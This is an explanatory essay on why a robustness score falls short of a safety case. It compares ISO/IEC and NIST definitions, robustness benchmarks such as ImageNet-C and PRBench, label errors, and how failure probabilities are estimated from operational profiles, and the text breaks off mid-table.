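# What a safety case needs beyond a robustness score

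## What do robustness, reliability and safety each claim?

A safety case is a written argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military equipment, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun writing them too. Much of the evidence AI developers already have is narrower than a safety case needs. A robustness score measures how well a stated property, such as accuracy, holds up in a test under stated disturbances, such as blurred images or misspelled questions. A safety case must conclude that the whole system, in the setting where people will encounter it, puts them at an acceptably low risk of harm. Getting from the score to that conclusion requires a claim about reliability, an estimate of harm and a decision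 about whether the risk is acceptable, and each of these needs information that the robustness test did not produce.

Robustness, reliability and safety are easy to confuse. *The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety*, an essay from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), opens with a university committee that receives a model evaluation. The evaluation's first page uses the words "robust", "reliable" and "safe", but the only evidence for them is one benchmark score.

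### Three definitions

Many current definitions of robustness, reliability and safety come from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their joint vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines all three terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted its wording in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

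Robustness, in that vocabulary, is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition comes from an earlier ISO/IEC document, which had "any" instead of "a variety of". The newer wording is more realistic, because nobody can test a system under all circumstances. Testers choose some disturbances, and the claim covers only those. A usable robustness claim therefore specifies both the property and the disturbance. For example, it could state that a program's accuracy falls by less than two percentage points when one word in twenty contains a typing error.

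Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, and ISO/IEC want the unit stated. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the system and its maintenance. A reliability claim need not involve any disturbance, but it does need a requirement, because "as required" has no meaning until someone has written down what the system must do and what counts as a failure. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also has a separate entry for cybersecurity, where reliability means only consistent intended behaviour and results, with no period or conditions. A claim of reliability in a security report may therefore not be based on a failure rate.

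Two definitions of safety are in use. In the 2022 vocabulary, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. That reads like a yes-or-no property. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which implies that some risk always remains. NIST quotes the stricter definition but, in the working part of the framework, asks organisations to show that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". In practice, that is the 2014 definition, which is the one of the two that a safety case could meet.

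A safety claim is about people in a particular use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates it sharply from claims about reliability or performance, because a safety claim about a machine-learning component holds only for the system around it, its role there, the environment and the hazards present. The paper gives the example of a program that detects road signs. The program can identify a sign correctly, and so pass a test that scores only the label, but misjudge where the sign is. A car on a motorway could then obey a sign for the exit lane and brake on the main carriageway.

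### A summariser that is consistently wrong

Suppose a pharmacy offers customers a program that summarises medicine leaflets and answers questions about them. One leaflet limits a painkiller to four doses a day, but the program gives the limit as six.

Testers now add spelling errors to the question, and the summariser answers six every time. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a draft standard on testing neural networks, calls this property stability, the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The summariser is perfectly stable on this question. A score that reported only the change in accuracy would not expose the problem either, because the answer is wrong with or without the spelling errors and the change is therefore zero.

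The service then runs for 180 days without an outage. If forty customers a day ask about the painkiller, it gives the same false answer 7,200 times. The outline of this example comes from *The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety*, which calls such a system "robustly wrong and reliably harmful".

Whether the service was reliable depends on what the pharmacy required. If it required an answer within five seconds, the service was reliable. If it required the correct dose limit, the service failed 7,200 times and was at most consistent. Part of the gap between reliability and safety therefore comes from a badly written requirement, and the pharmacy could remove that part by requiring correct answers. The rest would remain. A summariser that gets 99.9 per cent of dose limits right may be reliable by an agreed standard, but the pharmacy would still not know how many people the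 remaining 0.1 per cent will hurt, or how badly.

### Where usage differs

Specialists disagree about which of the three terms contains which. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), a quality model for AI systems, classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, and the 2025 draft repeats that classification. On this view, a robustness result is evidence of reliability. But the same clause of the 2023 standard also lists reliability among the conditions under which robustness should hold, so each term seems to contain the other. Both documents keep the old phrase "under any circumstances", although the ISO/IEC draft also requires a description of the system's domain of use and of the disturbances it is likely to meet.

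NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) discusses robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable", next to accuracy. Unlike other definitions, it says that a robust system should also behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings, which makes part of safety a condition of robustness. This wording may change, because the online edition of the chapter carries a notice that the framework is being revised.

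Other vocabularies define these terms differently. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, uses "dependability" as an umbrella term for reliability, maintainability and availability, and sometimes includes safety in it and sometimes treats the two as overlapping. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* preserves a 2010 definition of robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Two honest evaluators could test the same program and report opposite results if one used this definition and the other used the 2022 one. The leaflet summariser is not robust by the 2010 definition, because it never functioned correctly on the question, but it is robust by the 2022 definition, because it maintained its level of performance, even though that level was bad.

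The word "robust" in a report gives readers little information until they know which property the evaluators measured, and against what. Readers don't need to decide which hierarchy of these terms is correct.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers use the words harm, hazard and risk as the 2014 ISO/IEC guide defines them. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the pharmacy, the hazard is the false dose limit on the screen. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

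The probability of harm depends on how many people the hazard reaches, whether a hazardous event follows, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. All 7,200 customers saw the wrong limit, but only some will have taken a fifth or sixth dose, and some of those will have noticed the label on the box in time. The severity of harm to the others depends on the drug, the dose and their health. The spelling test doesn't measure any of these factors.

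Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The guide ranks design changes first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because design measures tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the summariser, a design change would be to make it display the leaflet's own sentence about doses instead of composing an answer. A guard would check every number in an answer against the leaflet. Information would be small print telling customers to read the leaflet themselves. The design change might remove most of the risk while leaving the summariser's robustness score on all other questions unchanged.

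The small print would probably do little, and the pharmacy could not use customers' ignoring it as an excuse. The guide extends the analysis to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It is easy to predict that customers will rely on a summary to avoid reading the leaflet.

The guide also cautions against the word "safe", because the public often takes it to mean protection from all hazards, which no product offers. It therefore recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". A product can offer a tolerable risk, which is one that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as the same. The acceptance criterion, the rule for judging whether a level of residual risk is acceptable, has to come from outside the measurements.

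### What a safety case contains

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a standard definition under which the argument and its evidence must together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in one stated use and one stated setting. Engineers also speak of assurance cases, a wider class that covers properties other than safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) has the same core for all of them: claims, with argument and evidence to support them. Assumptions belong on the page too, because they mark the limits within which the argument holds. For the summariser, with a number check now in place and with invented figures, a very small case might run:

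- Claim: for adults who look up a dose limit, the summariser adds no more than an agreed, very small risk of overdose.
- Argument: an overdose needs a wrong limit on the screen and a customer who acts on it; the number check makes wrong limits rare, and the label on the box stops most customers from acting on those that remain.
- Evidence: logs of 20,000 dose questions, with two wrong limits on screen; a study of how customers use the label.
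- Assumption: the leaflets in the database are up to date.

The last line can undo the other three. If the manufacturer lowers the limit and the pharmacy does not update its database, the check will still compare each answer with the old leaflet, and the logs will show no new errors.

The argument is the part of a safety case that people most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is backed by evidence, but with no reasoning to show why that evidence would establish the claim. Many engineers draw their cases as diagrams to make such gaps visible. In Goal Structuring Notation, which Paterson and colleagues use, the engineer breaks a top claim into smaller claims, states the strategy behind each division, and continues until a piece of evidence can settle each one.

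Safety cases originated in Britain. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965, and the country's nuclear regulator still gives its inspectors a guide, ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The practice spread offshore after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations in 1992 required the regulator to accept the case before the operator could lawfully go ahead. Railways came under similar rules in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its own standards. A safety case puts the burden of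 argument on the operator, partly in the belief that close licensing by the state tends to move responsibility away from operators and discourage innovation.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues welcome this but find it incomplete, because the AI safety cases mostly concern release, while safety engineers traditionally start a case at design and maintain it until the system is retired.

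### From a score to a decision

Getting from the spelling test to the claim about overdoses takes three steps. The first is to turn the results of disturbance tests into a probability of failure in real use, which requires knowledge of the operational profile, the mix of inputs and situations that the system will meet. The second is to turn that probability into an estimate of harm. In the third, a risk owner, a named person or body with the authority and duty to make the decision, accepts or refuses the residual risk. According to the TAIRC essay, robustness evidence can strengthen a reliability case and reliability evidence can strengthen a safety case, but each transition requires further assumptions, measurements and decisions.

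| Step | Assumptions to add | Measurements to add | Who decides, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| From disturbance tests to a failure probability | The tested disturbances resemble those in real use | How often each kind of input occurs; failure rate on each | The operator, with domain experts: what counts as a failure |
| From a failure probability to an estimate of harm | How people act on wrong outputs; whether protections fail together | Exposure, detection of errors, severity of injuries | Safety engineers, with domain experts: which hazards and which people to include |
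| From an estimate of harm to acceptance | The use and its benefits will stay as described | Residual risk, with its uncertainty, against the acceptance criterion | The risk owner: accept, refuse or restrict the use |

NIST allow for each of these additions but do not supply them. They warn that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. They list robustness and reliability among the things that safety metrics should reflect, which makes both part of the safety judgement. They decline to prescribe a risk tolerance because, they say, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the application.

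A safety case doesn't always need a figure at every step. If a design change removes a hazard, the probability of the failure that used to cause it no longer matters. But where figures are needed, an error in one carries into those that depend on it. Suppose the pharmacy's testers concentrated on spelling, but most wrong answers in real use come from out-of-date leaflets, and the true failure probability is ten times their estimate. Even if every later step is correct, the estimate of harm will be too low by a factor of ten, and the risk owner will accept ten times the documented risk.

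## What does a robustness test measure?

Researchers have developed many robustness tests on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, partly because it is easy to blur a photograph without changing what it shows.

A carmaker testing a program that reads road signs has to settle six things before a result such as "80 per cent robust" means anything. Its engineers choose the property that should hold, for example that the program names the sign correctly. They choose a type of disturbance, such as fog, and a severity, such as visibility of 50 metres. They also choose a metric, which could be accuracy on the foggy images or the fall in accuracy compared with clear ones, and a pass mark, say 90 per cent. Finally, they record the version of the system and its training data, because a retrained program may behave quite differently. Changing any of these can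 change the score or whether the program passes.

### Averages over common corruptions

One way to choose disturbances is to imitate what weather and cameras do to pictures. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

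Fog usually obscures an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide them by the errors of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline. For each type of corruption:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same five)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7, which means that it makes, on average across the corruption types, about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. It does not mean that ResNet-50 gets 76.7 per cent of corrupted images wrong. Its corruption error is 57 for brightness, 66 for fog and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

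Every type counts equally in this average, however rare it may be where the system will work. (Weighting the types by real use is a separate job.) An engineer who sees only the average can also miss a severe weakness, as these invented accuracies for two sign readers show:

| Disturbance | Sign reader A | Sign reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80% | 92% |
| Blur | 80% | 90% |
| Brightness | 80% | 92% |
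| Fog | 80% | 46% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

In fog, A misreads one sign in five and B misreads more than half.

Real networks behave like this too. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. A network trained on noisy images averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy across 15 corruptions, against 77.3 per cent for an ordinary one, but on fog it scored 71.9 per cent and the ordinary network 90.0. The paper's explanation is that noise mostly spoils fine detail, so the noise-trained network learned to rely on coarse patterns, which fog alters. This explanation is incomplete, because training a network on artificial noise with the same coarse patterns as fog reduced its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74 to 46 per cent.

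The choice of metric can reverse a result on the same data. Yin and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images deliberately altered to cause errors. It raised average accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108, because the mCE divides the network's error rate on each disturbance by that of the baseline, here the ordinary network. On brightness, the ordinary network was wrong only 5 per cent of the time and the adversarially trained one 13 per cent, a ratio of about 2.6. On one kind of noise, errors fell from 46 to 31 per cent, which is a bigger change in percentage points but moves the ratio only from 1 to about 0.7. The mCE therefore penalises new errors on easy disturbances heavily. Somebody has to decide whether that weighting suits the intended use, as it may for a carmaker whose cars mostly drive in good light.

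Hendrycks and Dietterich also offer a relative version of mCE, which first subtracts each network's errors on clean images. By that measure, networks had made almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNet family, because most of their gains on corrupted images came from classifying images better in general. Even plain mCE figures may not be comparable, since researchers have run ImageNet-C with slightly different software, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

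### The worst nearby input and the proportion that fail

A worst-case test takes an image and searches for the most damaging change within a small distance of it. The distance is often a limit on how much any one pixel can change. If the search finds a change that makes the classifier wrong, the image counts as a failure. The score is the share of test images that don't fail. A proportional test instead draws random changes within the distance and counts how many cause an error.

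The formula for the proportion needs five symbols. Let x be an image, y its true label, f the classifier, and d a random disturbance no larger than r, drawn from a stated distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of x, PR(x, r), as the probability that f(x + d) = y. The proportion of nearby inputs that fail is what remains:

failing share(x, r) = Pr[f(x + d) ≠ y] = 1 − PR(x, r)

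Testers estimate how often a classifier fails on noisy images by sampling. If they make 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph and the classifier gets 24 of them wrong, its failure rate for that photograph is about 2.4 per cent. They then average the failure rates over the test images.

Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 229 models. For ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10, they report:

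| Percentage correct | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.85 | 83.83 |
| After the strongest worst-case search | 0.0 | 46.34 |
| Under random noise, r = 0.03 | 97.64 | 99.63 |
| Under random noise, r = 0.1 | 61.65 | 96.59 |

The ordinary network scores 0.0 on one test and 97.64 on another, and both figures are right. Nearly every image can be changed slightly in a way that makes the network fail, but mild random noise seldom produces such a change. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends worst-case measures for malicious settings and proportions for reliability and safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that a search that only checks whether a failure exists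 cannot show how robust a model is once it has found one. Using proportions seems right for fog and worn cameras, but it is less convincing where somebody gains from making the system fail, because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

The two scores in the table also have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues compute the worst-case score over all test images, but the proportional score only over images that the network classified correctly without noise. This makes the adversarially trained network look better under mild noise (99.63 against 97.64) than it is. Multiplying by accuracy on clean images gives about 84 per cent of all images correct for that network and about 93 per cent for the ordinary one, ignoring any errors that the noise corrects. At r = 0.1 the adversarially trained network is ahead, with about 81 per cent against 58. Which network is more robust therefore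 depends on how severe the noise is and on whether the score includes images that were misclassified without noise.

A proportional score depends just as much on the distribution of the disturbances. When Zhang and colleagues kept r at 0.1 but replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, the ordinary network's score fell from 61.65 to 44.2 per cent. Testers often don't know the true distribution, so *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses a conservative estimate.

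Averaging over images also hides how unevenly the failures are distributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how many images pass, where an image passes if the network correctly classifies a set share of its noisy copies. At r = 0.03, about 90 per cent of the images that the ordinary network first got right pass if the required share is 99 per cent, and 95 per cent pass if it is 90 per cent. So the network gets more than a tenth of the copies wrong for roughly one image in twenty, although the average is only 2.4 per cent. The carmaker would want to know if those images were all of one important kind, such as stop signs.

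### A classifier that always says "dog"

In the formula above, y is the true label. Many definitions of robustness leave it out and require only that the answer stay the same under small changes to the input. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical classifier that outputs "dogs" for every input. No disturbance can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust by these definitions, but it is useless. Like the pharmacy's leaflet summariser, it is stable without being correct.

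Some published tests measure only stability. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, shows a network a sequence of slightly changing frames and counts how often its answer changes between frames. The dog classifier would score zero, the best possible score. Such a test is useful for finding erratic behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness evidence can support a reliability claim only if testers measure robustness against the true label. They call this kind of robustness "astuteness".

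Zhang and colleagues count only the images that a classifier first got right, which is meant to exclude answers that are "robustly wrong". But consider the dog classifier, which labels every image "dog", on a test set with ten equally common categories, one of them dogs. It gets every dog right under any amount of noise, so its proportional score is 100 per cent. Only its 10 per cent accuracy on clean images shows the problem, so a proportional score of this type is of little use without the clean accuracy.

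Testers also have to know the true label of each disturbed image. They normally assume that a small change doesn't alter the label. Zhao and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier measurements on real image collections, in which images of different things were several times further apart than the distances robustness tests use. The assumption can fail for heavy fog, because dense enough fog hides the sign completely.

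The original labels can be wrong as well. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12 per cent of the old labels were incorrect and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. ImageNet-C reuses those images, so it inherits the errors. These errors matter most among the failures, which safety engineers want to study. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent had a correct label, showed a single object, and led no classifier to name anything in the image. Engineers should look at the failures before counting them. They should also check a sample of the passes, because a wrong label can make a wrong answer count as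 a pass.

### New images without any disturbance

Accuracy can fall even when nobody alters the images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and instructions to annotators. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on them, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

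Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If ten years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores, newer models, which had had more tuning, should have gained less on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

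Later studies have attributed much of the drop to how it was measured. The team had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who confirmed each label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured those shares again, corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, and left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that 48 per cent of images in the new set had several valid labels, compared with 16 per cent in the old. When they accepted any valid label, the gap between the two sets shrank to less than one point for 78 of 315 models, but it was as large as 11 points for others.

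The second explanation is less certain than it looks because different teams relabelled the two sets. Volkov and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the old images had several labels, twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues used. If the higher figure is right, the two sets differ less than the explanation requires. Either way, small decisions about which pictures to keep and which answers to accept changed the scores by several points but barely changed the ranking. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing between two models, but a safety case depends on the scores themselves.

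Familiarity with the test can raise a score. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, but developers now train on huge collections of web images, many of them already blurred or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain. One large network classified 99.8 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 24.6 to 88.2 per cent of distorted ones, depending on the distortion. After training on the same distortions, it scored between 67.4 and 97.8 per cent.

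Test questions can leak into a language model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input, and that removing credit for these items changes the models' ranking. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which used small models and mathematics problems, found that with even one copy of the test in the training data, models beat the best score the study projected for any amount of clean training.

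### Attackers who adapt

A worst-case search can miss damaging changes, so the true robustness score can be lower than the reported one but never higher. Some methods can prove that no damaging change exists, but Dong and colleagues note that these methods do not scale well to large models.

One training method in *PRBench* concentrates on the disturbances that cause a network the most trouble, and was designed more for random noise than for attackers. A network trained this way classified 41.79 per cent of images correctly under one standard attack, 33.45 per cent under a longer run of the same attack, and 0.0 per cent under a different standard attack. Reporting only the first figure would have been accurate but badly misleading. The adversarially trained network in the table above lost much less, going from 50.86 per cent against the weakest attack to 46.34 per cent against the strongest,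 and a score that stays this stable under stronger attacks is better evidence.

All of these are ready-made attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and design an attack for it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Success against a fixed set of attacks gives little assurance against adaptive ones. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that new defences "often quickly succumb to new attacks", with a few exceptions on small images. Yin and colleagues describe one reason. Several failed defences assumed that harmful changes are confined to fine detail, and an attacker who knows this can look for harmful changes elsewhere. A failed defence may still have some value, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one bypassed defence made networks substantially steadier under ordinary disturbances. But for a safety case that has to cover deliberate misuse, a score against known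 attacks is best treated as an upper limit on robustness at the time of testing.

### What a good test establishes

A well-specified test supports a narrow claim that other people can check. The carmaker might write that version 4.2 of its sign reader, trained without simulated fog, correctly names the sign in at least 90 per cent of 2,000 new photographs at each of five fog densities, using labels that two people have verified. Another laboratory could repeat the test. The carmaker could also rerun it after every update to catch a version that had got worse. The stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found suggest that such comparisons are more dependable than the score itself. Engineers could use the results by density to see where performance starts to drop, and so where the car should stop relying on the program.

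A robustness result applies only to the kind of disturbance tested. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) compares more than 500 models on images of wildlife, land use and cancer tissue. Accuracy on familiar data, robustness to changed conditions and robustness to attack were largely independent, so a good result in fog is not evidence that a model resists tampering.

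A bad result can be more conclusive than a good one. A single damaging change within the stated distance disproves the claim that no such change exists. The carmaker can also rule out relying on sign reader B in fog, where it misreads 54 per cent of signs, without knowing how often it is foggy.

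## How can robustness results support a failure probability?

The carmaker knows that sign reader B misreads 54 per cent of signs in fog. To predict how often it will misread signs on the road, the engineers also need to know how often drivers meet fog. Take a better sign reader, again with invented figures, that fails on 0.1 per cent of signs in clear weather and on 10 per cent in fog. If 98 per cent of the signs on its roads appear in clear weather and 2 per cent in fog, its overall failure rate is

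0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298%

or about three signs in a thousand. Fog causes two-thirds of these failures, although only one sign in fifty appears in it. A report that gave both conditions equal weight, as ImageNet-C does with its 15 corruptions, would show 5.05 per cent, which is seventeen times too high. If the carmaker then sells the same car in a region where 20 per cent of signs appear in fog, the failure rate rises to 2.08 per cent, seven times the original figure, with the program unchanged.

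The shares of clear weather and fog are a very simple operational profile. A full profile is a probability distribution over all the inputs and situations a system will meet in real use. The failure probability per use is the chance that the system mishandles the next input from that distribution. Dong and colleagues write it as λ and, because they study classifiers, call it the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi.

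A failure probability quoted without a profile is therefore incomplete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway system that detects a person on the tracks "with a sensitivity of 99.9999 %". This means the system misses at most one person in a million in the expected operating environment. The figure could be wrong for a line with more fog or sharper bends.

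Robustness tests usually contain a much larger share of difficult inputs than real use does, which helps engineers find failures. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes debug testing, used to find failures so that engineers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, used to judge whether a system is reliable enough for its intended use. Debug results can be used for acceptance testing if the engineers correct for how they chose the tests. Suppose they test the sign reader on 5,000 clear photographs and 5,000 foggy ones, and it fails on 5 of the clear ones and 500 of the foggy ones. The raw failure rate is 5.05 per cent. Multiplying each set's failure rate by its share of real use and adding the results recovers the correct rate of 0.298 per cent.

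The correction matters because users trigger some faults far more often than others. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

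### From two conditions to 62,500 cells

The sum for the sign reader is only as accurate as the 10 per cent failure rate it uses for fog. Morning mist and thick fog at dusk both count as fog, and if the test photographs showed mostly mist, the true rate could be much higher. Engineers can split the conditions further, until the inputs in each group are so alike that the mix within a group hardly matters. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), the paper with the classifier that answers "dogs" to everything, turned this idea into a method, and Dong and colleagues extended it.

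Dong and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a problem set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and a classifier has to assign each point to one of two classes. If the points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red light green would be dangerous, while labelling a green light red would only be annoying. They count both kinds of error. The task is to put an upper limit on the probability that the classifier gets the next random point wrong.

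They first cut the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same true label. The two closest points with different labels in their data are 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

For each cell i, they then estimate Op_i, the probability that the next point falls in it. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and averages the bumps, because a cell this small may contain no data points even if future points could fall in it. They estimate Op_i by multiplying the height of this average at the cell's centre by the cell's area. This step needs no labels, so a company can base it on large amounts of raw recordings. But the bumps have a width setting of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells get nearly equal probabilities and the estimated profile shows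 only broad trends. Bumps near the edge also extend outside the square, so anyone who repeats the calculation should check that the 62,500 probabilities add up to one.

Dong and colleagues use robustness testing to estimate the next quantity, λ_i, which is the classifier's failure rate inside cell i. They draw random points from the cell and record how often the classifier's answer differs from the true label. If the cell contains labelled data, they take the true label from those data. If the labels conflict, they set the cell's failure rate to 1, the most cautious value. If the cell is empty, they run the classifier on random points in it and treat the majority answer as the true label.

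Finally, they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products:

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

This is the sum for the sign reader when there are only two cells, clear weather and fog. Dong and colleagues also calculate a variance for every Op_i and λ_i and combine these into a variance for λ. The 97.5 per cent upper confidence bound on λ is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of that variance.

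### An estimate far below the test error

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens problem and to two more artificial data sets, one with sparse data and one with dense data:

| | Siemens problem | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test points | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average failure rate of the cells, unweighted | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Weighted estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
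| Upper bound on λ | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |

Weighting raises the Siemens estimate by 64 per cent because most of the data lie near the middle of the square, where the border between the two classes runs and the classifier makes most of its mistakes. With the sparse data, the profile is almost flat, so weighting changes the result by only 3 per cent.

The published upper bound for the Siemens problem, 0.0049, is suspiciously close to the estimate. The paper's table gives 0.000004 for this problem in a column labelled with the symbol for variance. The standard deviation would be the square root of that, 0.002. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.0039, so the stated formula would put the upper bound near 0.0088. Only skipping the square root gives the published bound, and the other two data sets show the same pattern to within rounding. Either the column holds standard deviations or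 the bounds are wrong.

The figure of 0.000004 listed as the variance for the Siemens problem must be the standard deviation. Most of the random errors cancel when analysts add up 62,500 separately estimated cells, so the variance would have been below 0.000001 even if Dong and colleagues had drawn only two points per cell, the fewest for which their formula works. The bound of 0.004899 follows correctly from the formula when 0.000004 is read as the standard deviation.

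A correct calculation can still give a misleading bound. The error rate on the test points is 0.0180, almost four times the estimate and about 3,000 standard deviations above it. The method assumes that the data are a fair sample of real use. If they are, the error rate on fresh test points is already an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two figures should roughly agree.

Chance probably does not explain the gap between the estimate of 0.0049 and the test error of 0.018. Dong and colleagues do not state the size of the test set, and with only a hundred or so points, two unlucky errors could produce a rate of 0.018. But the training error of 0.0005 requires at least 1,800 training points, and it would be odd to pair that many with such a small test set. With 500 test points and a true rate of 0.0049, the nine or more errors needed to reach 0.018 would occur about once in a thousand tries. The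 test error is also above the estimate in all three data sets.

The voting in empty cells explains more of the gap between the estimate and the test error. Suppose the classifier draws the border between the classes three cells away from where it should be. It then gives every point between the true border and the drawn one the same wrong label, so the vote is unanimous and the method records a failure rate of zero there. Only the cells that the classifier's border cuts through show any failures, and with two classes the recorded rate in an empty cell cannot exceed one half. If the data set had 5,000 points, at least 92 per cent of the cells would be empty. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the test error is nearly ten times the estimate, and narrowest for the dense data. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

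The cells with known labels may also look more reliable than they are, because the labelled points that Dong and colleagues plot for the Siemens problem are the ones used to train the classifier.

Dong and colleagues take the cells' low failure rate as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the rate may show only that the classifier's answers are stable. They could check by looking up the cells that contain the misclassified test points. If the recorded failure rates there are close to zero, the votes have hidden the failures. Until someone checks this, a safety case for the Siemens problem should use the test error of 0.0180, with a margin for the size of the test set, instead of the smaller estimate.

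### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly, which makes it possible to ask how an assessor could check each one:

| Assumption | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and the data show what it is | Partly, by measuring the distance again as labelled data arrive |
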